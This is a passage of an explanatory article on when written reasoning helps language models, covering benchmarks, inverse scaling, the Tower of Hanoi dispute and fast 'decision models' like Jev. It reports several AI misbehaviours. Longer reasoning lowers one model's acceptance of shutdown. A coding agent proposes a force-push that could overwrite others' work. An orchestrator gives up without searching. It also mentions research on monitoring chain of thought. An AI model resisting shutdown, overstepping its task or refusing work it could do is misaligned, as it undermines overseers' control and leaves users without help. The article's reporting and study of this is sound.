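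What a model learns from problems with checkable answers carries over to other work to some extent. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that one group of researchers found that reinforcement learning on mathematics generalized to other fields better than imitation training did. Another group found that this generalization was uneven, and that rarer kinds of task needed more training data of their own.

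### Where written steps help

Before reasoning models were common, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) combined a survey of published results with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought helped a lot on mathematics and logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, models were almost as accurate when they answered directly as when they wrote a chain of thought first, unless the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

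Kurtulush's measurements from 2026 show the same division. Three open models without reasoning training answered up to 800 questions from each test, once with room for little more than the answer and once with room for 2,048 tokens of working. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, direct | Llama-3.1-8B, with steps | Qwen-2.5-32B, direct | Qwen-2.5-32B, with steps |
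|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8 | 73.6 | 39.9 | 93.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 4.7 | 63.3 | 31.9 | 87.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.8 | 71.3 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 82.2 | 85.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 |

Within the mathematics tests, the accuracy of direct answers fell as problems needed more sequential steps, while accuracy with written steps stayed about level. This is stronger evidence for the depth argument than the averages, because mathematics tests differ from knowledge tests in many ways besides depth. The ARC figures are less informative because the models may have seen those questions in training, and a model that has memorized an answer doesn't need written steps.

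Programming did not fit the pattern neatly. Writing out steps raised the largest model's score by 23 points but lowered the smallest model's by 29.

### Accuracy and the thinking budget

A longer chain of thought helps mainly by reaching an answer that a shorter one has not yet reached. On the 2024 AIME exam, He and colleagues cut short the chains of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and forced it to answer. The model got 13% of the problems right with a quarter of its chain, 33% with half, and 60% with three quarters. The part of the chain that was left already stated the right answer for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems. So although average accuracy rises smoothly, accuracy on each problem rises in something closer to a jump, when the chain reaches the answer.

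Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by less than five points, because by then the model only has to find the sentence containing the answer. The order mattered while the model was writing the chain. Shuffling the individual tokens of a finished chain reduced accuracy to the level of an empty chain.

The token budget a model needs depends on the problem. On the rotation puzzle, the Qwen3 models gained nothing from a chain until they had 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 62% for four rotations but only 7.5% for twelve. The theory also limits how much a chain can be shortened. He et al. show that developers can remove repetition and detours, but if each step depends on the last, squeezing the steps into a few tokens reduces accuracy to that of a single pass.

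Step-by-step working can help with more than mathematics and planning. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared nine conventional and reasoning models on mathematics, science, calendar planning, navigation, spatial reasoning and some problems that are hard for any computer, and found that step-by-step working could help on all of them. Whether the benefit is worth the extra time is a separate question.

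### Separating the chain from everything around it

Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that reasoning models carry out research projects and are starting to push the boundaries of science. People often cite these successes first as evidence that long thinking helps, but a research system can also run many attempts in parallel, call other programs and check its own results, and one can't tell from a finished proof how much each of these contributed.

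Exam scores make it easier to separate the effect of reasoning within one attempt from the effect of repeated attempts. OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, and 83.3% when it made 64 attempts per problem and gave the most common answer. Repetition and voting added the extra 8.9 points without changing how the model reasoned in each attempt.

Parallel attempts matter more when a system can recognise a right answer. If one attempt at a hard problem succeeds 2% of the time, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The true gain is smaller because real attempts by one model tend to share mistakes. Voting would be unreliable here, since a common mistake could easily outnumber the two or so right answers, but a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language,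 can pick out the valid attempt. In this example, the chain of thought produces the 2% success rate and the search raises it to 87%, which would be impossible if single attempts never succeeded.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* found that much of the benefit of a chain of thought comes from carrying out symbolic operations accurately, and that a dedicated solver program does this better. So a model may do best by setting up the equations in its chain of thought and then passing them to a solver.

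Written steps also make checking easier. He and colleagues point out that a grader can verify a long solution in one pass if each step follows simply from a few earlier ones, because it can check all the steps in parallel. If a solution gives only its conclusion, the grader has to solve the problem itself. So a long chain can be useful even when a direct answer would have been right.

### What models now solve without written steps

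A task that needed written steps two years ago may not need them now. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests from September 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 97% on a set of grade-school word problems with no reasoning before the answer. Kurtulush's best open model got 40% on the similar GSM8K problems under a similar restriction. Astra also followed ten links in a lookup table without an error. That result is impressive but consistent with the depth argument, because ten links need at most ten rounds of lookup, or four with doubling.

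The testers used 31 sets of questions with short answers and 6 that asked for longer text, and told Astra to start its reply with the final answer. They wanted to estimate its *time horizon*, a measure of task difficulty that the evaluation group METR (2026) uses for AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Their best guess for Astra without written steps was 15 to 40 minutes, though they thought it could be as low as 8 minutes or as high as an hour. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated about 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

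The uncertainty comes largely from the tests being too easy. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of them, and a curve fitted to the short-answer results gave an estimate of 2.5 hours. The testers found this implausible, so they added ten imaginary tests of 2 to 96 hours and assumed, reasonably, that Astra would score zero on them. The estimate fell to 19 minutes. The length of task at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time changed less, from about a minute to a minute and a half.

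How long a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to its depth. Astra got 89% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 31% on sudoku and 15% on KenKen, a number puzzle in which the rows and columns constrain one another. On a science question, a person might spend a long time recalling or looking up facts that a model can retrieve in a few layers. A small grid puzzle may take a person only minutes, but nearly every deduction depends on an earlier one.

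For comparison, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites METR's estimates of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, on software tasks, where the models can write out their reasoning. The gap between five hours and 30 minutes suggests that written steps still matter a great deal for long work, but it doesn't measure how much the chain adds, because these models are older than Astra and the tasks are different.

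The researchers also tested adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition mathematics problem, and Astra's accuracy without reasoning rose by about 12 points from 77%. The numbers contain nothing about the problem, but the layers can use the extra positions for parallel calculations. This fits He and colleagues' account, in which filler makes a pass wider but not deeper, and so helps only with work that the model can split into parallel parts.

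*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives two possible reasons why models need fewer written steps. More capable models may make fewer mistakes and so need fewer tokens to recover from them, or their design may let them compute more for each token. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, which adds depth without adding weights. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts a report by *The Information* that Astra uses this technique. Pachocki did not deny it, but said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes comparing designs by the longest run of dependent calculations that does not pass through readable text.

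Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, also affects how well it reasons without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do this better when their base model (the model after pretraining and before any further training) has a lower perplexity, and that some design changes also help. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 5 means that, on a geometric average, the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of one in five.

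So the ability to answer hard questions at once closely tracks progress in pretraining, the stage before developers train models to think at length. One plausible reason is that a better-trained network stores more intermediate results and gets more done in each layer, so it can recall steps it once had to write down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also presents evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. This correlation doesn't identify the cause, because developers tend to improve their data, model designs and computing power at the same time, and any of these can lower perplexity.

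## What a long chain of thought does not add

Written steps help most on problems where the prompt already determines the answer and the model only has to work it out, as the eight links in the pointer puzzle determine where the path ends. Agents also face questions that more reasoning can't answer. For example, an agent writing a weekly report can't work out which layout its employer wants if nothing it has read gives a hint.

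### Thinking and finding out

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, makes this exact. It measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(X; C) is the number of bits that knowing C removes, on average, from the uncertainty about X. Let X be the hidden fact, C everything the model has to go on, and T the chain of thought it writes. C has to include what training stored in the weights as well as the context. If the model generates T from C alone, then

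I(X; C, T) = I(X; C).

In other words, the chain of thought adds no information about X beyond what C gives. The left side equals I(X; C) + I(X; T | C), where the second term is the information the thoughts add about X once C is known. The model produces its thoughts from C and from random choices among likely tokens. Those choices are independent of X, so the second term is zero.

Suppose the employer wants one of eight formats, which differ in three ways: one page or several, table or prose, conclusion first or last. If all eight are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The agent could write twenty pages about what employers usually like, or make a hundred attempts and choose the most common answer, and it would still have one chance in eight of being right. Three yes-or-no questions to the employer are enough, because each answer gives one bit. "Should it fit on one page?"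 leaves four formats, "Do you want a table?" leaves two, and "Should the conclusion come first?" leaves one.

Thinking does help the agent choose its questions. If it asks about one complete format at a time, the first answer will be "no" seven times out of eight, and the question yields only 0.54 bits on average. It would need 4.4 questions on average and sometimes seven. Sending a draft to an employer who rejects it without comment has the same problem, because the rejection rules out only one format.

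The example depends on the formats being equally likely. If C included an old email in which the employer complained about long reports, an agent that thought for longer might notice it. The formula also covers only thoughts that the model produces from what it already has. If the model pauses its chain of thought to run a search or message the employer, the result or reply is new information.

The formula also implies that thinking gives no information about the product 17 × 24, since the two numbers already determine it. This is true in Shannon's sense, because his theory ignores how much computing it takes to get from the data to the answer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) changes the definition to take account of it. The paper's example is a message encrypted with a known public key. With unlimited computing power anyone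 could decrypt it, so in Shannon's sense the encrypted message is as informative as the plain one, but it is almost useless to anyone with a normal computer.

Their measure starts from a family V of prediction rules that the reasoner is able to run. Hᵥ(X | C) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in the family can achieve when it predicts X from C. (Surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the truth.) The usable information is the amount by which C lowers this figure:

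Iᵥ(C → X) = Hᵥ(X | ∅) − Hᵥ(X | C),

where ∅ means no information. Decrypting the message raises its usable information from about zero to a large amount, so computing can create usable information. A chain of thought does the same when a model writes 340, then 68, then 408.

Part of the original argument survives. Xu and colleagues prove that if C and X are independent, the usable information is zero for every family of rules, so limits on computing give thinking no way to find the employer's format. They also prove that a smaller family of rules never leaves less uncertainty than a larger one. Shannon's measure is the case where the family contains every possible rule, so

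Hᵥ(X | C, T) ≥ H(X | C, T) = H(X | C).

A chain of thought can therefore reduce a limited reasoner's uncertainty towards the floor that C sets, but never below it. That floor is zero bits for the product and three bits for the format. Better training lowers the floor for facts about the world that weights can store, but not for a preference the employer has told nobody.

Agents sometimes reason about a question when they should look up the answer. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which an orchestrator, a model that directs other models and tools, did worse with thinking turned on. In one case, it reasoned that an online document was out of reach and returned a disclaimer without trying a search. In another, it searched for confirmation of a strong prior belief about part of the question, whereas without thinking it sent a neutral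 query and succeeded in one call. In a third, it did a calculation in its chain of thought and gave a confident wrong answer instead of running code, as it did without thinking. Thinking could have solved the calculation, but it could not have retrieved the document. These examples come from a collection of failures, so they don't show how often thinking has this effect.

### Common sense

A model's weights usually hold what it needs to answer a common-sense question, so the information argument does not rule out that thinking helps. The evidence that it does is weak. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) built 2,000 questions around ten mental shortcuts that Kahneman describes, such as judging every travel deal against the first one seen. Each question had an intuitive answer (System 1) and an analytical one (System 2). An expert wrote the first ten examples,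 GPT-4o generated the rest, and the expert revised about a fifth of the answers. The team then trained small models to prefer one style of answer or the other and compared them on ten tests.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3-8B on five of the tests, with one of the two training methods they tried.

| Test | Original model | Trained on intuitive answers | Trained on analytical answers |
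|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 82.5 | 80.8 | 89.9 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 90.7 | 77.2 | 94.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 71.4 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.6 | 68.2 | 60.9 |

The analytical style improved arithmetic scores but either left common-sense scores unchanged or lowered them. It is uncertain whether the style does harm, because the loss on StrategyQA was 6.7 points with one training method and 0.2 with the other. The intuitive style never raised Llama's common-sense scores by more than 1.4 points, which could easily be noise.

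This experiment also does not test the length of a chain of thought, because the researchers matched the two kinds of answer at about 82 and 84 tokens. They did this because raters tend to prefer longer answers. "System 1" here therefore means a paragraph in a confident tone, not a one-pass answer. The analytically trained models used more words like "might" and "possibly" and gave lower probabilities to their own tokens.

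Llama-3-8B is old and small, but results on common sense have remained mixed with newer models. *BrainBench* (2026), a benchmark whose models include Claude Opus 4.6, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means, since the model could reconsider its first, literal reading. It hurt on tricks of wording and everyday physics, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer. On questions about what other people believe, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that long deliberation was correlated with failure and that moderate length did best. Ambiguous questions could explain the correlation by causing both long chains and wrong answers, but capping thinking tokens reduced the failures, which is better evidence that the length itself caused some of them.

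### Patterns that are hard to put into words

People do worse on some tasks when they put their thinking into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) adapted six such tasks for language models. In the clearest case, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden grammar and had to decide whether a new string followed it too. The test used 100 grammars and 4,400 new strings, half of which broke the grammar by a single letter. People can learn such grammars without being able to state the rules, and in one experiment they did worse when asked to verbalise.

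GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it wrote a chain of thought. Guessing would give 50%. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no worse. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7% on a sample of 440 problems where GPT-4o, answering directly, got 94%. These two models differ in more than their reasoning, so the gap between them is less informative than GPT-4o's drop.

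Face recognition showed the same effect. The generated faces shared an age group, hair colour and five other features, so a description in words could not tell them apart. All six vision models did worse when they reasoned in words. In another task, a simple rule gave the right label for most items but had exceptions. Writing out reasons made every model slower to learn the labels, and one needed 331% more rounds.

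On the other three tasks, the models did not consistently share the human weakness. People get worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other when they try to explain how both could be true, but a chain of thought generally helped models, which know formal logic from their training text. It also helped them choose between options with many features, probably because all the features fit in a model's context but not in human working memory. On a puzzle about tilting glasses of water, where people do better by imagining the movement, a chain of thought made little difference.

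Xu and colleagues' theory rules out this kind of harm because they assume that a reasoner can always ignore an input, so having it is never worse than having nothing. But a language model may be unable to ignore its own chain of thought. In the grammar task, it may well use weak evidence from all 15 strings when it answers directly, whereas when it reasons first, it may write down a rule that captures only part of that evidence and follow the rule.

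The models in these experiments date from 2024. Results for newer models are more mixed on a loosely related kind of task, questions about the individual characters in a text. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when the prompt contained one example, and Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way on four tasks it already did well on. But in a letter-counting test in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, six newer models scored 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. The gains were mainly on invented words, whose letter counts the models could not have memorised. Thinking seems to help with questions about characters when the model doesn't already get the answer in a single pass.

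### Longer thinking that lowers accuracy

Accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then falls, according to the studies surveyed in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to elicit this fall and tested nine models on them. They either told the model how much to reason, or had it answer each question five times with no set length and ranked the answers by length of reasoning.

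The simplest task names two things, such as an apple and an orange, and ends by asking how many fruits there are. Up to five irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of Python code appear in between. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. With five irrelevant statements and no set reasoning length, DeepSeek R1 got 70% right in its shortest attempts and 30% in its longest. OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored the probability statements, and with the code it improved when the researchers told it to think more.

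The models' written reasoning helps explain the errors. Models kept returning to the irrelevant numbers even after considering the obvious answer, as if everything in the prompt had to matter. They also mistook easy questions for famous hard ones. One prompt includes the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the question is how many rooms there are. The models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. Extra distractors tended to raise accuracy here, most clearly for o3, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

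A more realistic task asked models to predict students' grades from data about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the grade. When the prompt had no examples, Claude Opus 4 relied on study hours if it answered without reasoning. As its reasoning got longer, it relied more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Several other models showed no clear trend. When the prompt included 16 other students with their real grades, Claude Opus 4 relied on study hours at every reasoning length. The examples showed how grades depend on habits, which the model had been trying to work out by reasoning alone.

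On logic-grid puzzles, where a solver combines clues to fill in a table, Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1 all did worse in their longer attempts at the same question. Differences in question difficulty therefore can't explain the result, but early mistakes might, since a model may write more while trying to repair them. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, results on the puzzles were mixed, and Opus 4 improved, declined and recovered as its budget grew. The counting results are firmer because Claude's accuracy fell even when the researchers controlled the length.

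The researchers designed these tasks to produce a decline, and they found none on standard arithmetic tests, including one that adds irrelevant facts to the problems. The models are also from 2025, and developers have since replaced them.

Researchers disagree about why accuracy falls as chains get longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites one account in which small errors accumulate at a rate that depends on how hard each step is, and the best chain length shrinks as models improve. It proposes instead that models are limited by how much they can attend to at once. It also cites research on "underthinking", in which models abandon lines of reasoning too early. Models in that research used 225% more tokens on wrong answers than on right ones and switched approach 418% more often. Some long chains may therefore fail because the model starts too many lines of reasoning without finishing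 any.

Longer thinking can change a model's stated preferences as well as its accuracy. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about their developers switching them off. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of acceptance fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other questions about AI risk showed no clear trend, so the effect seems specific to particular models.

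### Thinking and nudges

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* tested whether reasoning protects agents from the designs that steer human shoppers. The researchers ran 3,600 agents on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning either off or set to high. Each agent bought six groceries in a simulated online shop, choosing between two products for each. Some agents found one product already selected, and others saw one labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so an agent that ignored the design would pick the promoted one half the time.

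| Condition | Chose the promoted product, no reasoning | Chose the promoted product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 49% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning made the agents a little less likely to accept a preselected product and slightly more likely to follow the label, but some models changed much more. With reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of keeping the preselected product fell from 84% to 48%, the rate expected of an agent that ignores the nudge. GPT-5.4-mini's rate of following the label rose from 91% to 99%. The Claude models already chose the promoted product every time in some conditions, so reasoning could not raise their rates there.

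Following the label may have been reasonable. The user had expressed no preference between the products, and a satisfaction rating looks like much stronger evidence of quality than a preselected box. More thinking led the agents to give more weight to the cue that looked informative, as it probably should have. But the researchers had assigned the labels without regard to quality, and an agent could not discover this by reasoning about the page. It would have needed to find independent reviews or ask the user. The experiment used a simulated shop and only two kinds of nudge, so other designs might produce different results.

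### The Illusion of Thinking dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple, led to a public argument in June 2025 over whether reasoning models reason at all. The study tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks.

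On the easiest puzzles, models did as well or better without extended thinking. On puzzles of medium difficulty, thinking gave a clear advantage. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero, which happened at around eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became too hard for them, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, made no real difference.

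Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely drafted, that the test was at fault. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so listing the solution for 15 disks would take over 300,000 tokens, far more than the models could produce. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. River Crossing, in which actors and their agents have to share a boat, has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the Apple researchers had marked these cases as failures. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy, but there were too few trials for firm statistics.

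Each side conceded some points. Lawsen corrected an early estimate of the token cost and accepted that the collapse came well before the output limit, but argued that models were choosing to stop early. The Apple researchers dropped the unsolvable River Crossing cases and the towers of more than 12 disks. They pointed out that with eight disks the first illegal move came at around move 40 of 255, and that most models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. DeepSeek R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens.

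Independent tests supported parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so output length was not a constraint. It still failed from about eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where very few solutions exist. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 reached their limit at seven or eight disks, although no output had reached the length limit. Output limits therefore can't explain the failures at eight disks, though they would have stopped any model on much larger towers.

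The Apple result is weaker evidence that models don't reason. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that genuine reasoning would degrade gradually, while pattern matching would collapse abruptly. But their formula for success, the chance of getting each move right raised to the power of the number of moves, gives a steep drop for any solver that occasionally slips. A solver that errs once in 1,000 moves would finish eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% and twelve disks 2%. The models failed sooner and less regularly than this. Claude 3.7 got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. This irregularity is better evidence of an unreliable method than the collapse is.

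Utsho and colleagues extended the tests to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy still dropped sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than half, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Those models are no longer the latest, and judging by the research projects Pachocki describes, puzzle scores have been a poor guide to what reasoning models can do elsewhere.

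A long chain of thought does not guarantee that every step is right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out that an error rate of one in 1,000 would be excellent on most tests but makes failure inevitable over a very long run of steps. The paper's system, MAKER, made no mistakes in solving the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. The Apple researchers had ruled out outside tools because they wanted to measure unaided reasoning, but an agent at work can write a program to solve the puzzle and run it.

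## When an agent should act at once and when it should think first

Thinking before an action takes time, so an agent should keep thinking only while the expected improvement in the action outweighs the delay. Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, traces this rule to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who argued in 1991 that a program should compute only when the benefit outweighs the time it takes. Bailo also cites a 2013 theory by Amitai Shenhav and colleagues, in which the brain exerts cognitive control when the expected benefit outweighs the effort.

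### The value of thinking

Suppose a right action is worth *G* more than a wrong one. A fast model is right with probability *q*, a slower reasoner is right with probability *r*, and waiting for the reasoner costs *c*. The agent should think first if

(*r* − *q*) × *G* > *c*.

In Bailo's experiment with the video game Doom, a small fast model picked the right command 56% of the time and a reasoning model 69%. If a right action were worth $10 more than a wrong one, that 13-point gain would be worth an average of $1.30 per action. An agent that sorts old invoices overnight should think first, because nobody is waiting. An agent buying something whose price rises by 20 cents a second should think first if that takes five seconds and adds $1.00 to the price, but act at once if thinking would take twelve seconds and add $2.40.

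The 13 points are an average, but the rule applies to each decision separately. If the fast model has a 95% chance of being right about one invoice, even a perfect reasoner could add only 50 cents. If it has a 30% chance and the reasoner still has 69%, thinking is worth $3.90. So before it starts to think, the agent needs to estimate how likely its first answer is to be right. Thinking is worth nothing when it can't improve the action, so the agent that doesn't know which report format its employer wants should ask instead.

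Thinking once can also help with several decisions. If a plan guides the next ten actions, the agent is delayed only once and may benefit on each of them, provided the situation doesn't change too much while it carries them out.

Deciding when to stop thinking is harder, because the benefit of a chain of thought often comes late. In He and colleagues' tests on the AIME exam, for example, the third quarter of a model's chain raised its accuracy more than the second did. An agent that continues only while the next few seconds of thinking seem worth the time might stop just before more thinking would have helped.

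### Decision models

Many of an agent's choices are small, such as which tool to call next or whether a command is safe to run. A decision model makes such a choice in one forward pass, without writing text. These models became widely known in mid-September 2026, when TypeSafe AI, a company co-founded by the former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida, released one called Jev. Almeida (2026) calls them "System One models" in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, using the term in Roitman's sense rather than Kahneman's.

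Software sends Jev a *state*, either plain text or structured data, and one or more questions. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three types of question. A Choice question asks for one option from a list, a Score question places the state on an ordered scale, and a Noul question (short for Bernoulli, the probability distribution of a yes-or-no event) asks whether a statement is true. Jev returns a probability for each option or level, or for "yes". It answers the questions in parallel, and no answer affects another.

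*What is Jev?* (Jevals, 2026) describes a coding agent that was assigned to fix a login test and proposed a command that would force its own version onto the main copy of the code. Jev estimated a 0.91 probability that the command could overwrite other people's work and a 0.23 probability that the task needed it. Given the options of running the command, asking a person or blocking it, Jev gave 0.50 to asking and 0.49 to blocking. The surrounding software has to turn these numbers into an action.

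TypeSafe AI advises developers to ask only for judgments that a knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds, and to split up anything that needs longer reasoning. To rate a startup's pitch with Jev, for example, a developer would ask separately about market size, technical feasibility and how the product differs from its rivals, then combine the scores in code, so that the developer does some of the deliberation in advance.

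An ordinary language model can do the same job if software reads its probabilities instead of its text. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, labelled the options A, B, C and so on, ran one forward pass and looked at the probability of each letter as the next token. If A gets 0.60, B 0.30 and C 0.05, dividing each by their total, 0.95, gives 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05. Across 37 public datasets, Jev beat the open model Qwen3.8-27B, used this way, on 27 and lost to it on 9. The evaluation took 346,009 requests to Jev and cost less than $10.

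Jev did best where a decision depended on the gist of a short text, scoring 96.5% on whether film reviews were positive and 99.6% on identifying a language. It did badly where the answer needed close reading or several steps, scoring 35% on short mystery stories. Almeida's claim that Jev "*can't* hallucinate" is true in the sense that it can't return an option that isn't on the list, but it can still choose the wrong one.

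### Training for honest probabilities

TypeSafe AI trains Jev with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are correct. Rewarding only right answers doesn't teach calibration, because a right answer earns the same reward whether the model was sure or guessing.

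One way to teach it is to penalise the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability *q*, the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term doesn't depend on *p*, so the penalty is smallest when *p* = *q*. For answers that are right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.0. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. According to *Bongard* (2026), independent developers who imitate TypeSafe AI's method use rewards of this type.

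Deußer and colleagues found Jev's probabilities on Choice questions well calibrated overall, but results vary with the task. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) used Jev to sort messages into 77 kinds of request. When Jev's confidence was 1.0, it was right 97.5% of the time, but when its confidence was 0.6 to 0.7, it was right only 44% of the time.

An error of this size can reverse a decision about whether to think. With the same 69% reasoner and $10 stake, thinking appears to be worth 40 cents when Jev's stated confidence is 0.65, but it is worth $2.50 if Jev is really right 44% of the time. Islam reduced the calibration error by a third with 50 labelled messages and a single number called a temperature. Software divides the model's raw scores by this number before converting them into probabilities, so a larger number makes the model less confident.

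### Price and speed

Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and its output is free. Almeida gives its response times as 70 to 500 milliseconds, against 3 to 329 seconds for frontier language models. TypeSafe AI claims that Jev is up to 193.6 times faster and 444.6 times cheaper. *System one”模型引爆AI圈* (喻, 2026) reports that these figures come from four workflow tests that the company designed, with reference answers made by other models. The company accepts that the figures are at the high end of what users will see. *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026) identifies those models as GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 and points out that the tests measure agreement with them, not correctness.

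Jevals measured a much smaller advantage for Jev, whose median response took 0.44 to 0.48 seconds, compared with 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for six language models. A thousand decisions cost $0.029 to $0.043 with Jev and $0.023 to $1.50 with the language models, so at least one of them could be cheaper than Jev. The size of the advantage depends mainly on which model Jev is compared with, and is large against one that reasons at length but small against a quick one that replies in a few words.

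Jev is still cheap enough for work that nobody would otherwise do. paddo ran it on 9,081 uncertain product matches that had been waiting for human review but weren't going to get it. The job took 13 minutes and cost 32 cents.

### The open models and a worry about black boxes

In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recommends "System One models", which he would rather call "decision models", for spam detection, labelling and ranking search results, but he is uneasy that they return only a number. A language model's explanation of its decision may be unreliable, but Jev gives none. When Willison asked Jev "Good city?" about each city in the San Francisco Bay Area, it ranked Cupertino first and East Palo Alto last. He hopes nobody will use Jev to rank job applicants, because a single number could hide all kinds of bias.

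Within a week of Jev's release, developers were building open versions on top of existing language models, such as Kev, which is based on Qwen 3.5 and comes in three sizes. *SO-Arena* (Li, Dong et al., 2026) tested 21 models on 2,919 tasks, ranging from recognising emotions to using tools. Two reasoning models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, scored highest overall, though they didn't lead in every field. The best decision models scored about ten points below Luna. Every open decision model answered within 0.3 seconds on one GPU, tens of times faster than the GPT-6 models.

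The researchers also showed the models each question with its options in 12 other orders, and again with the right option removed. A reliable model should keep its answer when only the order changes, and give a higher probability to "none of these" when the right answer is missing. JevAny-27B was the most reliable of the 18 decision models in this part of the study but eighth in performance.

### Passing the hard decisions to a reasoner

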